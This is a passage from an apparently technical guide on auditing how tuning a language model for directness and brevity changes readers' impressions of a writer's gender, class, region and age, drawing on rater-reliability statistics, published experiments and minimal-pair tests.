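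This is the closest the study comes to measuring tuned directness, but the match is loose because the dominance score comes from individual words. A sentence like "It's getting too much water" is direct without containing any words that score high for dominance. The researchers also counted hedges, which are not among the ten strongest predictors in any of their comparisons. This doesn't prove that readers ignore hedges, because short texts contain few of them.

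The largest coefficient in the regression was for the number of lexical words (roughly, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), and texts with more of them sounded more feminine. This is weak evidence that shortening an answer would make it sound more masculine, because the three sources differ in length as well as subject, and the paper doesn't mention adjusting the regression for the source.

Together, the text features explained 11% of the variance in ratings. With an alpha of 0.22, only about 22% of the variance comes from differences between texts that readers agree on. The rest comes from readers disagreeing about the same text, which no feature of the text can explain. The features therefore account for about half of the variance they could explain, though the researchers picked them using the same 510 texts, which inflates the figure. When the regression compared only neutral and masculine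 ratings, the features explained just 4%. If directness moves an assistant's answers from neutral to slightly masculine, counting features may be a poor way to predict that shift.

### How many readers an audit needs

Low agreement between individuals doesn't make their average useless. Averaging keeps the part of the ratings that readers share, while their disagreements partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k readers when r is the reliability of one:

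reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.22 and ten readers, this is 2.2 ÷ 2.98, or 0.74. If a second panel of ten comparable readers rated the same texts, the two panels' averages should correlate at about 0.74.

| Readers per text | Approximate reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.85 |
| 32 | 0.90 |

These figures are approximate because alpha is not exactly the quantity the formula requires, and because the formula treats readers as interchangeable. High reliability also doesn't show that the ratings measure the right thing. For example, guidelines that gave every reader the same stereotype would raise agreement but make the study worse.

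When a developer checks a classifier against the average opinion of ten readers, the reliability of that average limits the correlation. A classifier that perfectly matched the average opinion of all possible readers would still correlate with the average of ten at only about 0.86, the square root of the reliability, 0.74. A correlation of 0.6 with the ten therefore corresponds to about 0.7 with all possible readers.

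For measuring the average shift, more prompts are usually worth more than more readers per text. Ratings in the study by Chen and colleagues had a standard deviation of 1.22, so their variance was about 1.49, and disagreement makes up 78% of that, or 1.16. Suppose the true shift varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula for repeated answers also works for k readers per version and n prompts:

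variance of the average shift = (0.25 + 2 × 1.16 ÷ k) ÷ n

A developer who can pay for 1,000 ratings of each version could have ten readers rate each answer to 100 prompts, which gives a standard error of 0.07 points. Using 500 prompts and two readers per answer lowers it to 0.05. The developer needs ten readers per answer only to draw conclusions about particular answers.

Each reader should rate equal numbers of baseline and tuned answers. Someone who hears everything as masculine will then raise both averages equally.

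### Who the readers are

Women and men may judge the same text differently, but studies disagree about how. In Chen and colleagues' study, women tended to rate texts as more feminine than men and non-binary people did, and the gap grew as raters became more confident. In the chatbot experiment by Fadaei and colleagues, however, women rated the models as slightly more masculine than men did when the instructions were near the middle of the scale. Both differences were small. In the first study, a statistical model that included raters' gender explained only 3% of the variance before accounting for individual raters and texts.

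Results like these don't yield a standard correction, so a developer needs a panel that resembles the product's users and has to assign readers to versions at random. If women rated texts 0.3 points more feminine than men did, and made up 40% of the baseline's readers but 60% of the tuned version's, the tuned version's average rating would be 0.06 points more feminine even if the texts were identical.

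Results are also worth reporting separately for each group of readers, which requires deliberately recruiting enough people from the smaller groups. Only 19 of the 1,060 participants in the chatbot experiment identified as non-binary, genderfluid or agender, too few for a fair comparison. Both studies recruited only in the United States, and readers elsewhere may have different expectations.

### Chatbots told to sound masculine or feminine

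That experiment is the best evidence on how gendered recent models sound to people. In October 2026, each participant had five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. The system prompt set one of seven levels, from "very masculine" to "very feminine", and instructed the model to reflect it in its tone, wording and communication style. The prompt gave no examples, so the style depended on each model's own associations with masculine and feminine language. After each chat, participants rated their partner on the same seven levels. Half of them saw the scale running from masculine to feminine and half saw the reverse, so a habit of choosing the left-hand side could not favour one gender.

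These are the average ratings across 5,264 chats, where 0 is very masculine and 6 is very feminine:

| Level in the prompt | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Very masculine (0) | 1.76 |
| Moderately masculine (1) | 1.98 |
| Slightly masculine (2) | 2.27 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine (3) | 2.73 |
| Slightly feminine (4) | 3.52 |
| Moderately feminine (5) | 3.88 |
| Very feminine (6) | 4.27 |

The averages rise at every step, but they cover less than half of the scale. A model told to be "very masculine" came across on average as slightly masculine. Individual ratings at each level had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.5, so the mild average could mean that most readers found the text only mildly gendered or that they disagreed.

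Under masculine prompts, the models sounded most masculine in chats about sports and least masculine in chats about relationships. These differences mostly disappeared under feminine prompts. An audit that used only one topic could therefore misjudge the size of the shift.

When the prompt asked for neither gender, the average was 2.73 (95% confidence interval roughly 2.64 to 2.82), a small but clear lean towards masculine. Fadaei and colleagues warn against treating this as how the models sound by default, because a model told to avoid both styles may not write as it usually does. Participants also knew they were talking to an AI, so any who already thought of AI as male might have given the same rating to very different text. Comparing two versions of a model avoids this second problem, since readers bring the same belief to both.

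In the transcripts that the researchers quote, replies under masculine prompts were shorter and more direct. Some participants found them "logical" or "to the point", and others found them "blunt" or "rude". The experiment doesn't show that making a model shorter and more direct will make it sound masculine, because it randomised the instruction about gender and not the directness of the replies. The instruction also changed many other things. For example, replies under feminine prompts contained "aww" and "sweetie", and the absence of these words from the masculine replies may have mattered more to participants than the directness did. A developer who tunes for directness might not change how the model uses such friendly words.

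The researchers also present the shorter, more direct replies as illustrations and don't report how common they were. The prompt limited every message to 200 characters, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of cutting a long answer to a quarter of its length.

The design would be easy to adapt to directness. The seven levels could run from "very indirect" to "very direct", with no mention of gender in the prompt, and participants could still rate how masculine or feminine the model sounded. Any change in the ratings would then result from asking for directness, though the request might also change other features of the text that affect the ratings.

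### What users say about the chatbots they already use

Surveys can measure how gendered chatbots seem in ordinary use, with no instruction about gender. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Of the about 1,360 people who used chatbots at least weekly, 46.6% thought of chatbots as ungendered, 25.1% as more male than female, and 15.7% as more female than male. The rest answered "both" or "unsure".

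Participants described the chatbots they typically interact with, so their answers may reflect a product's name, reputation or spoken voice as well as its writing. Voice probably plays a small part, because 87% of regular users mainly received text. The participants came from an online panel and were probably more digitally engaged than the general public. A survey like this can show that many users give chatbots a gender, but not which features of the writing lead them to do so.

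The lean towards male goes back at least to 2023. Wong and Kim asked 400 people to give ChatGPT a human first name. Of the names that people classed as male or female, 81% were male. The most common name was "Chad", perhaps because it sounds like "ChatGPT", but dropping every name that began with "Ch" only reduced the figure to 78%. However, people who watched a video of ChatGPT offering emotional support rated it as more female than male. That could be due to the warm wording or to the task itself, since people associate emotional support with women.

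In 2023, 93% of people judging a short video chose "neutral", while 47% of regular users in the later British survey chose "ungendered". This difference doesn't show that people have started to think of chatbots as more gendered, because the British survey asked about products people used every week and offered different options.

### When readers can't name the gender but still judge the writer

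Readers can judge women's and men's writing differently even when they can't guess the writer's gender better than chance. The communication researcher Anthony Mulac called this the *gender-linked language effect*. According to Hancock and colleagues' summary of this work, people who read transcripts of speech could not identify the speaker's gender, but they rated women's words higher on "socio-intellectual status" and "aesthetic quality" and men's words higher on "dynamism".

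"Aesthetic quality" is close to warmth. According to Education Week's *Research and Reports* (1985), Mulac found that the dialogue of female characters in children's television made girls seem "nice", "sweet" and "pleasant".

In 1986, Mulac, Bradac and Lundell looked for the wording behind the effect. They used one-minute transcripts of 30 university students' first speeches in class, in which 11 trained coders counted 35 language features. A combination of 20 features identified every speaker's gender correctly, but with that many features and only 30 people, a formula can separate almost any two groups, including random ones. The more useful result is that 13 of the features also predicted the readers' ratings in the expected directions. However, the students gave different speeches, so readers may have responded partly to what the students said.

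Later work connects these features with the qualities that developers tune. In *Empirical support for the gender-as-culture hypothesis*, Mulac et al. (2001) asked people to rate sentences containing 16 features that earlier studies had linked to women or men. People rated the six features linked to men as more direct and succinct, and nine of the ten linked to women as more indirect, elaborate and emotional. So a developer who asks for short, direct answers may be asking for features that Mulac's readers would have found more dynamic but less pleasant. This is an inference from several studies, none of which tuned a text and then measured the traits.

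The results from Hancock and colleagues fit half of the effect, since readers judged gender correctly for 53% of the stories about illness or injury and 45% of the transcripts in a second experiment, in which women, men and transgender women described a painting. The readers did not rate status, aesthetic quality or dynamism, so the study can't test the other half. In the descriptions of the painting, speakers who hedged more sounded slightly less feminine, the opposite of the stereotype. This could easily be chance, because there were 33 transcripts and the procedure picked the best predictors from more than a dozen, but it is still a reason not to assume which way hedging will change readers' judgments.

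If Mulac was right, an audit that asks only about gender can miss a change that matters to the writer. Suppose a model tightens a woman's cover letter, and readers are as unsure of her gender as before but now find her more forceful and less warm. An employer might then treat her differently. So the audit should also ask readers to rate the writer's warmth, status and dynamism. A change in the status rating is a reason to ask what education and income they imagine the writer has.

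Tuning can make an assistant sound less warm without making it sound more masculine, because directness might make anyone seem colder. It helps to compare the fall in warmth with the difference between women's and men's writing. If readers rate women's advice 0.2 points warmer than men's on the same topics, and tuning lowers the assistant's warmth by 0.1, the fall is half the gap. A fall of 0.6 would be three times the gap, and "colder than either" would describe the result better than "more masculine".

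It is best to have one group of readers rate a text's traits and another rate its gender. A reader who has just called a text feminine may also call it warm to be consistent, which would make the two ratings seem more closely linked than they are.

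## Measuring shifts in class, region and age

Class, region and age have no obvious equivalent of the scale from feminine to masculine. Class has no agreed label, because income, education and occupation can suggest different classes. For example, a plumber may earn more than a lecturer. Region has many possible answers, and writers reveal it through spelling, vocabulary and grammar. Age is a number, but words that sound young may instead be typical of one generation or one website. Each trait therefore needs its own questions for readers and its own markers to count.

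### Choosing a measure of class

Surveys often let people classify their own class. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) describes the usual method, in which people place themselves on a ladder from one to ten, with the most privileged at the top. Their answers reflect where they feel they stand, which can differ from where their income would place them.

Auditors can show readers the same ladder and ask where they think the writer stands. Auditors should also ask about education, income and occupation separately, because tuning might affect only one of them. If readers of a tightened cover letter assume the writer has a better degree but the same salary, a single class score would hide that difference.

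Researchers who study text seldom know any of these things about the writers. Lucie Flekova and colleagues (2016) studied the writing style of Twitter users whose incomes earlier researchers had estimated from the jobs in their profiles. Users with higher estimated incomes wrote tweets that were harder to read, and style still predicted income after the researchers controlled for age. Angelo Basile and colleagues (2019), who also had to estimate the writers' status, found a similar pattern in restaurant reviews.

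In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inferred class from the Reddit forums people posted in. The lower-status posts came from forums about money trouble and frugality, such as r/povertyfinance, and the upper-status posts came from forums about hobbies that earlier research links to wealth, such as golf and sailing. They kept only users active in at least three forums in the same group and took one post from each, which gave 1,988 lower-status and 1,689 upper-status posts.

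Nobody asked these people about their incomes, so the researchers checked the labels by calculating seven readability scores. Six differed in the direction Flekova's results predicted. This is reasonable support for the labels, but the same scores can't also be new evidence that readability indicates class.

### Brevity, hedging and markers of class

The Flesch–Kincaid formula, one of the seven, estimates the American school grade that a reader needs to have reached:

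grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The lower-status posts averaged grade 7.04 and the upper-status ones 7.18, a gap of 0.14 grades. The two houseplant replies differ by about 5 grades. The hedged one ("I think it might be getting a bit too much water, so perhaps let the soil dry out first?") scores grade 5.5, with 19 words and 22 syllables in one sentence. The direct one ("It's getting too much water. Let the soil dry out.") scores grade 0.5, with 10 words and 12 syllables in two sentences.

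The formula is unreliable on texts this short, but the example shows that tuning can easily change the score far more than the two groups differ. Cutting the hedges and splitting the sentence lowered the score by about 35 times the gap between the groups. A developer would be wrong to read this as a fall in perceived class, because neither group writes nearly that simply. The gap between the groups may not come from sentence length, since the upper-status posts also had longer words, which raise the score on their own, so it is better to measure sentence length and word length separately.

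Other results from the Reddit posts are more relevant to tuning and suggest the opposite shift. Upper-status posts were shorter, with a combined count of about 135 words and punctuation marks per post, compared with 159 for lower-status posts. Lower-status posts had higher rates of pronouns, verbs and adverbs, including downtoners, which are words such as "slightly" and "almost" that weaken what follows. Some downtoners are also hedges, and the hedge "I think" contains a pronoun. So a model that gives short answers without hedges may resemble the upper-status group in length and word choice while its readability score moves towards the lower-status group.

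All of this is inferred from differences between forums, which also differ in subject. Someone explaining why they can't pay the rent may write more, and use "I" more often, than someone asking about golf clubs, regardless of income. Bassignana and colleagues argue that structural features like these don't depend on the subject, but that is hard to accept for first-person pronouns. A safer comparison would use PASTEL, in which people with different levels of education described the same pictures, though education is only one part of class.

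A language model's imitations of writers from each class are a poor substitute for real texts as a reference. Bassignana and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each post and asked them to complete it. When the prompt didn't mention class, the models adapted their style only slightly. When it named the writer's status, all four exaggerated the difference in word length, using shorter words than real lower-status posters and longer words than real upper-status posters. For some other features, they reversed the real difference.

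### AI-assisted writers seem better educated and richer

Readers' guesses about class can change much more than these small differences between forums would suggest. The best evidence comes from *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of their paper on political opinions. For each of three propositions about British politics, writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on only the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph.

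The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed it only 23% of the time, and usually very little. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. The 10,017 readers then rated all 10,008 paragraphs on 29 qualities, including the writer's likely education, income, age, gender and ethnicity. Each reader saw ten paragraphs, and about ten readers rated each one. The main comparison leaves out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because they would probably not have sent the AI's version to anyone.

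With AI, writers seemed better educated, richer and more likely to be native speakers of English. The results are odds ratios, which are easier to interpret with a starting point. The starting shares in this table are invented:

| Readers' guess about the writer | Odds ratio | Share without AI | Share with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education above a given level | 5.3 | 30% | 69% |
| Income above a given level | 4.4 | 30% | 65% |
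| Native speaker of English | 4.1 | 80% | 94% |
| White | 1.1 | 80% | 81% |

For education, 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 5.3 gives 2.27, which is a share of 69%.

All 29 ratings changed significantly, including those for perceived gender and age. Röttger and colleagues plot the gender and age results but do not describe them in the text, where they summarise the demographic changes as a move towards more privileged groups. Age is one of five ratings with ordered categories, and for each of these the three AI models shifted readers' guesses in the same direction. A significant change may still be small here, because each question received about 100,000 answers, which is enough to detect an odds ratio as small as the 1.1 for seeming White.

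### How the statistical models affect the numbers

The odds ratios come from *mixed-effects models*, regressions that allow for the habits of individual readers. For a question with ordered answers, such as education, the model is

log-odds that reader r answers above level k = β × AI + uᵣ − θₖ

The variable AI is 1 for an AI-assisted paragraph and 0 for the writer's own. The term uᵣ is higher for readers who tend to think every writer is well educated, and θₖ sets how hard it is for a rating to be above level k. The odds ratio is e^β, so an odds ratio of 5.3 corresponds to a β of 1.67.

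This ratio describes the change for one reader with fixed habits. The change in the pooled answers of many readers is smaller, because some would have guessed "university" for nearly any text and others for almost none. If u had a standard deviation of 1.5, the pooled odds ratio would be about 3.5. The shares in the table would then describe a typical reader and overstate the change across the panel. A developer who wants to know how many readers will change their guess should report the panel's shares alongside the odds ratio.

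Röttger and colleagues also tried to allow for differences between writers and between propositions, but those models did not converge reliably. The published models therefore treat ten readers' ratings of one paragraph as independent evidence about AI, even though a single unusually well-written paragraph could influence all ten. This makes the error bars too narrow, which can hardly matter for an odds ratio of 5.3 but leaves more doubt about one of 1.1. Averaging each paragraph's ratings, subtracting the human version's average from the AI version's, and resampling whole writers would avoid the problem.

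### What the AI had to work with

The ratios for education and income also combine very different kinds of help. In some cases the AI received the writer's full paragraph, but in others it received only a number from 0 to 100 and had to invent the reasons. On the 20 qualities with a 100-point scale, readers' ratings moved by an average of 10.2 points when the AI had only the number and 9.8 when it had the bullet points. Both shifts are about twice as large as those described earlier for the full paragraph, where "improve" changed impressions slightly more than "rewrite". A model told to "improve" a paragraph may add arguments or polish as well as change the words, which is all that "rewrite" requires.

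An odds ratio of 5.3 probably overstates the effect on someone who pastes in a cover letter, because that person is like the writers who supplied a full paragraph. It is unclear by how much, because the 20 averaged qualities don't include education or income.

The experiment tested general writing assistance. None of the prompts asked for brevity, directness or fewer hedges, and the AI's paragraphs were supposed to be about as long as the writers' own, so the shift in perceived class doesn't depend on shortening the text. AI-assisted writers seemed more confident, which may partly reflect more direct wording. But their paragraphs also seemed clearer and much more informative, and either quality could make a writer seem better educated.

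The experiment found compression and a loss of accuracy as well. For 22 of the 29 qualities, ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied significantly less. Variance makes no sense for categories such as ethnicity, so Röttger and colleagues used *entropy*, which is highest when readers' answers divide evenly among the options and zero when everyone agrees:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

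The same measure works for guesses about region. If readers divide a set of writers equally among four regions, the entropy is 2 bits. If they place 70% in one region and 10% in each of the others, the entropy is 1.4 bits. In a later version of the paper, the researchers also compared readers' impressions with what writers reported about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate.

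### Correcting one impression changes others

Writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing their apparent demographics, yet they approved the paragraphs that did so. Röttger and colleagues tested whether warnings would change this in a study of another 669 writers. Some saw a message that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, some saw a message that it makes writing clearer, and others saw both. The messages had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. None of the messages mentioned class, so a job applicant might react differently to a warning about appearing richer.

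The researchers had more success in correcting exaggerated opinions with *reranking*, the method described earlier that chooses among several AI versions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the readers' ratings to make two predictors. One predicts how extreme readers will find an AI-written paragraph. The other uses the writer's bullet points to predict how extreme they would have found the writer's own paragraph. For each candidate, the system calculates

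δ = |predicted stance of the AI's paragraph − 50| − |predicted stance of the writer's paragraph − 50|

A positive δ means the AI's version exaggerates, and a negative one means it moderates. The system calculates each candidate's penalty by multiplying the size of δ by 0.688 for exaggeration or 0.448 for moderation, and picks the candidate with the lowest penalty. Exaggeration has the larger weight because more writers objected to it. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 70 and two candidates score 78 and 60. Their penalties are 8 × 0.688 = 5.5 and 10 × 0.448 = 4.5, so the system picks the second, although its score is further from 70.

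With ten candidates to choose from, the exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 3.4. The side effects mentioned earlier tended to be largest for the qualities that readers most associate with extreme opinions:

| Quality | Correlation with extremity in readers' ratings | Reduction in AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.60 | 27% |
| Clarity | 0.52 | 27% |
| Knowledge | 0.28 | 17% |

Across all the other qualities, a higher correlation with extremity generally went with a larger reduction (r = 0.72). Writers had liked seeming clearer and more knowledgeable, which probably explains why fewer of them preferred the reranked paragraphs.

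A developer could use the same method to preserve perceived education. When the writer supplies a full text, readers or the first predictor can rate it directly, so the second predictor isn't needed. The second predictor's average error of 9.3 points was larger than the exaggeration it helped to correct. But if readers infer education from clarity, the method will tend to choose less clear paragraphs, and writers may reject them. Röttger and colleagues say that reranking could target other distortions, but they tested it only on political stance.

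### Native language and national variety

The large shift towards seeming a native speaker is related to *native-language identification*, in which a classifier predicts a writer's first language from their English. The prediction can also indicate region, because a first language suggests where someone comes from. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* uses eight groups, which are speakers of American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

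The study's test set has 50 abstracts of computational linguistics papers from each group in each of three periods: up to 2015, 2016 to 2022, and 2023 to 2025. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 1,600 other abstracts to identify the groups. They assigned an author a language only when the country of the author's institution matched a model's guess based on the author's name. The labels are therefore estimates, and this method leaves out, for example, most Americans with Chinese names.

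Three models then revised the abstracts under three instructions: to proofread, to raise the writing to the standard of a good publication, and to fix grammar, spelling and phrasing. No model classified its own rewrites, so the Qwen classifier was used on Gemma's, the Gemma classifier on Qwen's, and both on GPT-4o's. For the oldest abstracts, GPT-4o's revisions lowered the F1 score from 0.73 to 0.46 with the Qwen classifier and from 0.72 to 0.53 with the Gemma one. Random guessing would score about 0.13, so the revisions weakened the signal but left much of it in the text.

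The paper argues that rewriting pushes texts towards American English. One can check this by calculating how many abstracts received each label, which is 50 × recall ÷ precision. These are the approximate numbers out of 400, before and after GPT-4o's revisions, where a perfect classifier would give each label 50 times:

| Abstracts and classifier | Labelled American | Labelled British | Labelled Korean |
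|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015, Qwen | 58 → 114 | 43 → 19 | 47 → 86 |
| Up to 2015, Gemma | 56 → 85 | 42 → 22 | 42 → 99 |
| 2023–2025, Qwen | 85 → 97 | 19 → 5 | 106 → 169 |
| 2023–2025, Gemma | 75 → 55 | 18 → 9 | 106 → 222 |

The "British" label became rare in every case, which is good evidence that rewriting removes whatever the classifiers had learned to treat as British. The evidence for a shift towards American English is weaker. In three of the four rows the "Korean" label increased more than the "American" one, and in the last row the "American" label became less common. The classifiers probably learned to associate Korean authors with some feature of polished or recent prose, since GPT-4o is unlikely to make researchers from seven other groups write like Koreans. A developer who looked only at the falling F1 score would miss this pattern, so anyone auditing region should publish the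 whole distribution of labels.

Spelling may account for part of the British loss. If a model changes "colour" to "color", an alert reader will notice, but the change has nothing to do with directness. A developer can rerun the classifier after converting the originals and rewrites to one spelling. Any remaining shift must come from vocabulary or grammar. The developer can also easily measure spelling as the share of British forms among words that have both a British and an American form.

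Native-language signals in the originals began fading before chatbots arrived. The Qwen classifier's F1 score was 0.73 for abstracts up to 2015, 0.64 for those from 2016 to 2022, and 0.62 for later ones. Only the first drop was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that better machine translation started the trend around 2016, though changes in topics could also contribute. An audit that compares a model's rewrites with human writing from 2010 may therefore attribute to the model some changes that people had already made.

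The researchers tracked nine features over time, including hedging and sentence length. They included hedging because earlier work had linked it to Japanese writers of English, so telling a model to remove hedges might also remove a clue to the writer's native language. But the features they highlight as changing most are articles, subordinate clauses and the share of content words. They didn't measure any of the nine features in the rewrites, and the experiment doesn't show what happens to native-language signals when a model cuts only hedges.

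### Detecting dialect grammar

A classifier that labels a whole text can't show which regional features a rewrite removed. Detecting the features one by one can. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, tested how well software does this. African American English varies by region and signals ethnicity as well, but the method would apply to any dialect with distinctive grammar. They looked for five features:

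- habitual "be" ("he be walking to school")
- a missing form of "to be" ("she fun")
- a missing "-s" on a verb ("when he come down here")
- "is" or "was" with a plural subject ("what they was doing")
- multiple negation ("can't nobody tell you")

A linguist marked these in 100 excerpts from recorded interviews, each five turns long. The researchers then asked language models, one feature at a time, whether it occurred in each excerpt and which words showed it. They repeated each question five times and took the majority answer. At first the models reported many features that weren't there. The researchers told each model about this problem and had it write its own instructions, which helped:

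| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Earlier classifier based on BERT | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Precision is the share of reported features that were real, and recall is the share of real features that the detector found. Individual results varied widely around the averages. With the original instructions, fewer than a quarter of the missing "-s" endings reported by GPT-4.1 mini, or by Gemini without reasoning, were real. The human labels also have a weakness, because a single linguist made them and no speaker of the dialect checked them.

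Tuning a model for brevity could cause false alarms in a dialect detector. Terse writing often leaves out "is" and "are", as in "Soil too wet", and the detector might count this as the missing "to be" of African American English. None of the tests covered terse text, so a developer would need to check a sample of the tuned answers by hand before concluding that the model had started to use a dialect.

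The researchers also had the models write the next turn of each conversation from a one-line summary of what it should convey, with no mention of dialect. They counted dialect features with the BERT classifier because it was unrelated to any of the models under test. Gemini with reasoning was a much better detector, but it had written some of the text. The classifier found at least one feature in 5.0% to 7.5% of the generated turns and in 14% of the turns spoken by people. The human figure comes from only 100 turns, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 22%. Gemini used the fewest features with reasoning on, the setting in which it was best at recognising them, so a developer can't assume that a model will preserve a dialect because it can identify it.

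The share of texts with at least one feature also depends on their length. If a feature occurs once in every 160 words on average, about 14% of 24-word texts will contain one, but only 7% of 12-word texts will. For an audit of brevity, a better measure is the number of times the writer used the dialect form divided by the number of places where they could have used it. For the missing "to be", that means counting the forms of "to be" that the writer kept as well as those they left out.

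An assistant that answers in standard English has almost no dialect features to lose, so this method is most useful for rewritten human text. The developer marks every feature in the original and checks whether it is still there in the rewrite. For other regions, *DiaLLM* (2026) describes a classifier for 135 features from a database of English varieties. It matches 38 of them to Indian English, 30 to Northern British English and 20 to Australian English. One of the Australian features is "like" at the end of a sentence, as in "it was good, like". Paige and colleagues would have counted that "like" as a hedge, so a model told to remove hedges could delete a regional marker without changing anything that looks like dialect grammar.

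Text length also affects how easy it is to guess the right dialect by luck. *DialectLLM* (2026) tested models on conversations of one, two, four and eight turns. Always answering "British" would have been right 37% of the time in one-turn conversations but only 26% in eight-turn ones, perhaps because short texts fit several dialects at once. If accuracy changes after a model shortens a text, the developer should first check how much the accuracy of always giving the same answer has changed.

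### Separating age from generation and platform

A classifier that learned how teenagers write from the 2004 blogs that Chen, Roth and Falenska used may have learned the habits of a generation now nearly 40, since a person who was 17 in 2004 turned 39 in 2026. In texts from a single year, age and year of birth carry the same information, so separating their effects requires texts from different periods. Suppose 20-year-olds in 2006 used a word more often than 40-year-olds did. If they still use it more at 40, in 2026, than 40-year-olds did in 2006, the word is probably typical of their generation. If their use has dropped to the level of 40-year-olds in 2006, it is probably typical of young people.

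Following the same writers over time can also help separate the effects of age and generation. In 2003 the psychologists James Pennebaker and Lori Stone analysed language from more than 3,000 people in 45 studies, then the collected works of ten novelists, playwrights and poets. In both analyses, older writers used more positive words, fewer references to themselves and more verbs in the future tense. Ten famous authors are a small and unusual sample, but because both analyses found the same pattern, generation is less likely to explain all of it.

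Cues to age may not carry over from one kind of text to another. Sourati and colleagues found that older members of Congress used slightly fewer words about the future, whereas Pennebaker and Stone had found that older people used more. The difference may arise because politicians' speeches are a different kind of text from personal writing, but a developer who used these words as a marker of age would get opposite results depending on which study they followed.

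An age classifier can confuse differences between platforms with differences in age. Suppose most of the older writers in the training data kept blogs and most of the younger ones posted short messages. The classifier could learn that short texts come from young people, and any model that gave shorter answers would then appear younger. To check for this, a developer can train the classifier on some platforms and test it on others, and test whether truncating a text changes its predicted age.

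Nobody has measured how tuning for directness changes apparent age, and the available evidence conflicts. Deleting "I think" removes a reference to the writer, which should make a text seem older, based on Pennebaker and Stone's evidence. But several models in Lee's test classified a hesitant 17-year-old as an adult, so deleting hedges might lower their age estimates. When texts were translated or rewritten, classifiers mostly erred towards older authors, but the translation and rewriting changed much more than hedging.

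Asking readers to guess the writer's age in years shows the size of a shift, while asking them to choose between "young" and "old" hides any change that doesn't cross the boundary. If the text is very short, readers may fall back on the age of a typical user, say 35. A writer who had seemed 60 would then seem younger and one who had seemed 20 would seem older, leaving the average almost unchanged. The developer should therefore compare the spread of the guesses as well as the average, and ask readers how sure they are.

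## Testing which wording change moved the signal

A developer who finds that tuning has changed readers' guesses about the writer doesn't know which wording changes caused the shift. Suppose a model answers more directly after tuning, and readers rate its answers 0.40 points more masculine on a scale from 1 ("very feminine") to 5 ("very masculine"). The removal of hedges could explain this, but the tuning may also have removed greetings, exclamation marks and kind remarks that the developer wanted to keep.

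What the developer can do about a shift in the signal depends on which wording change caused it. If the answers sound more masculine because the tuning removed hedges, the developer can only fix this by restoring the hedges, which undoes the tuning. If the cause is the missing greetings, the developer can restore those and keep the directness, although Cho and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues both found that such corrections have drawbacks.

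### Putting the hedges back

The most direct test uses *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the feature under test. The developer takes the tuned answers, puts back only the hedges and has new readers score the result. With a greeting added to the first houseplant reply, the versions might be:

| Version | Text | Average score for all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Hi there! I think it might be getting a bit too much water, so perhaps let the soil dry out first? | 2.60 |
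| Tuned | It's getting too much water. Let the soil dry out. | 3.00 |
| Hedges restored | I think it might be getting a bit too much water. Perhaps let the soil dry out. | 2.75 |

In this invented example, restoring the hedges reduces the shift from 0.40 to 0.15. The hedges seem to account for 0.25 points and something else for the remaining 0.15. The developer can then test the greetings, or any other possible cause, in the same way.

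This works less well for brevity, because lengthening a short answer requires adding content. The restored text would then differ from the tuned one in content as well as length.

### When the remaining 0.15 is a separate effect

The 0.15 may be partly noise. With 500 prompts and two readers per answer, the earlier calculation gives a standard error of about 0.05, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25.

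The test also depends on restoring all of the hedging. If the baseline answers averaged three hedges and the restored ones average only two, each restored hedge lowered the score by 0.125. If hedges have equal effects, restoring a third would lower it by another 0.125, leaving only 0.025 of the shift unexplained. The restored hedges should therefore match the original ones in number, in kind and in the claims they soften.

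The developer can also make the opposite error and restore too much. Adding hedges makes an answer longer, and whoever adds them may also soften the tone in other ways. Comparing each edited answer with the tuned one word by word will reveal stray edits. To check whether the extra length affects the signal, the developer can add the same number of neutral words, such as "in this case", to another copy of the tuned answers.

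Even a perfect restoration leaves the assumption that hedges have the same effect whatever surrounds them. Bucholtz's point that features evoke a social type in combination is a reason to doubt this. The developer can check by creating a fourth version, which deletes the hedges from the baseline and leaves everything else alone:

| | Greetings and other wording as in the baseline | Greetings and other wording as in the tuned answers |
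|---|---|---|
| With hedges | 2.60 | 2.75 |
| Without hedges | 2.70 | 3.00 |

Here, deleting the hedges raises the score by 0.10 with the greetings present and by 0.25 with them absent. Perhaps a friendly greeting is enough to make a blunt answer sound gentle. The other changes in wording raise the score by 0.15 in hedged answers and by 0.30 in unhedged ones.

A developer who wants to keep the directness should use the 0.30 figure, because the model will be giving unhedged answers. Restoring everything except the hedges would lower the score from 3.00 to 2.70, and only 0.10 of the original shift would be unavoidable. The restoration test alone would have suggested that 0.25 was unavoidable.

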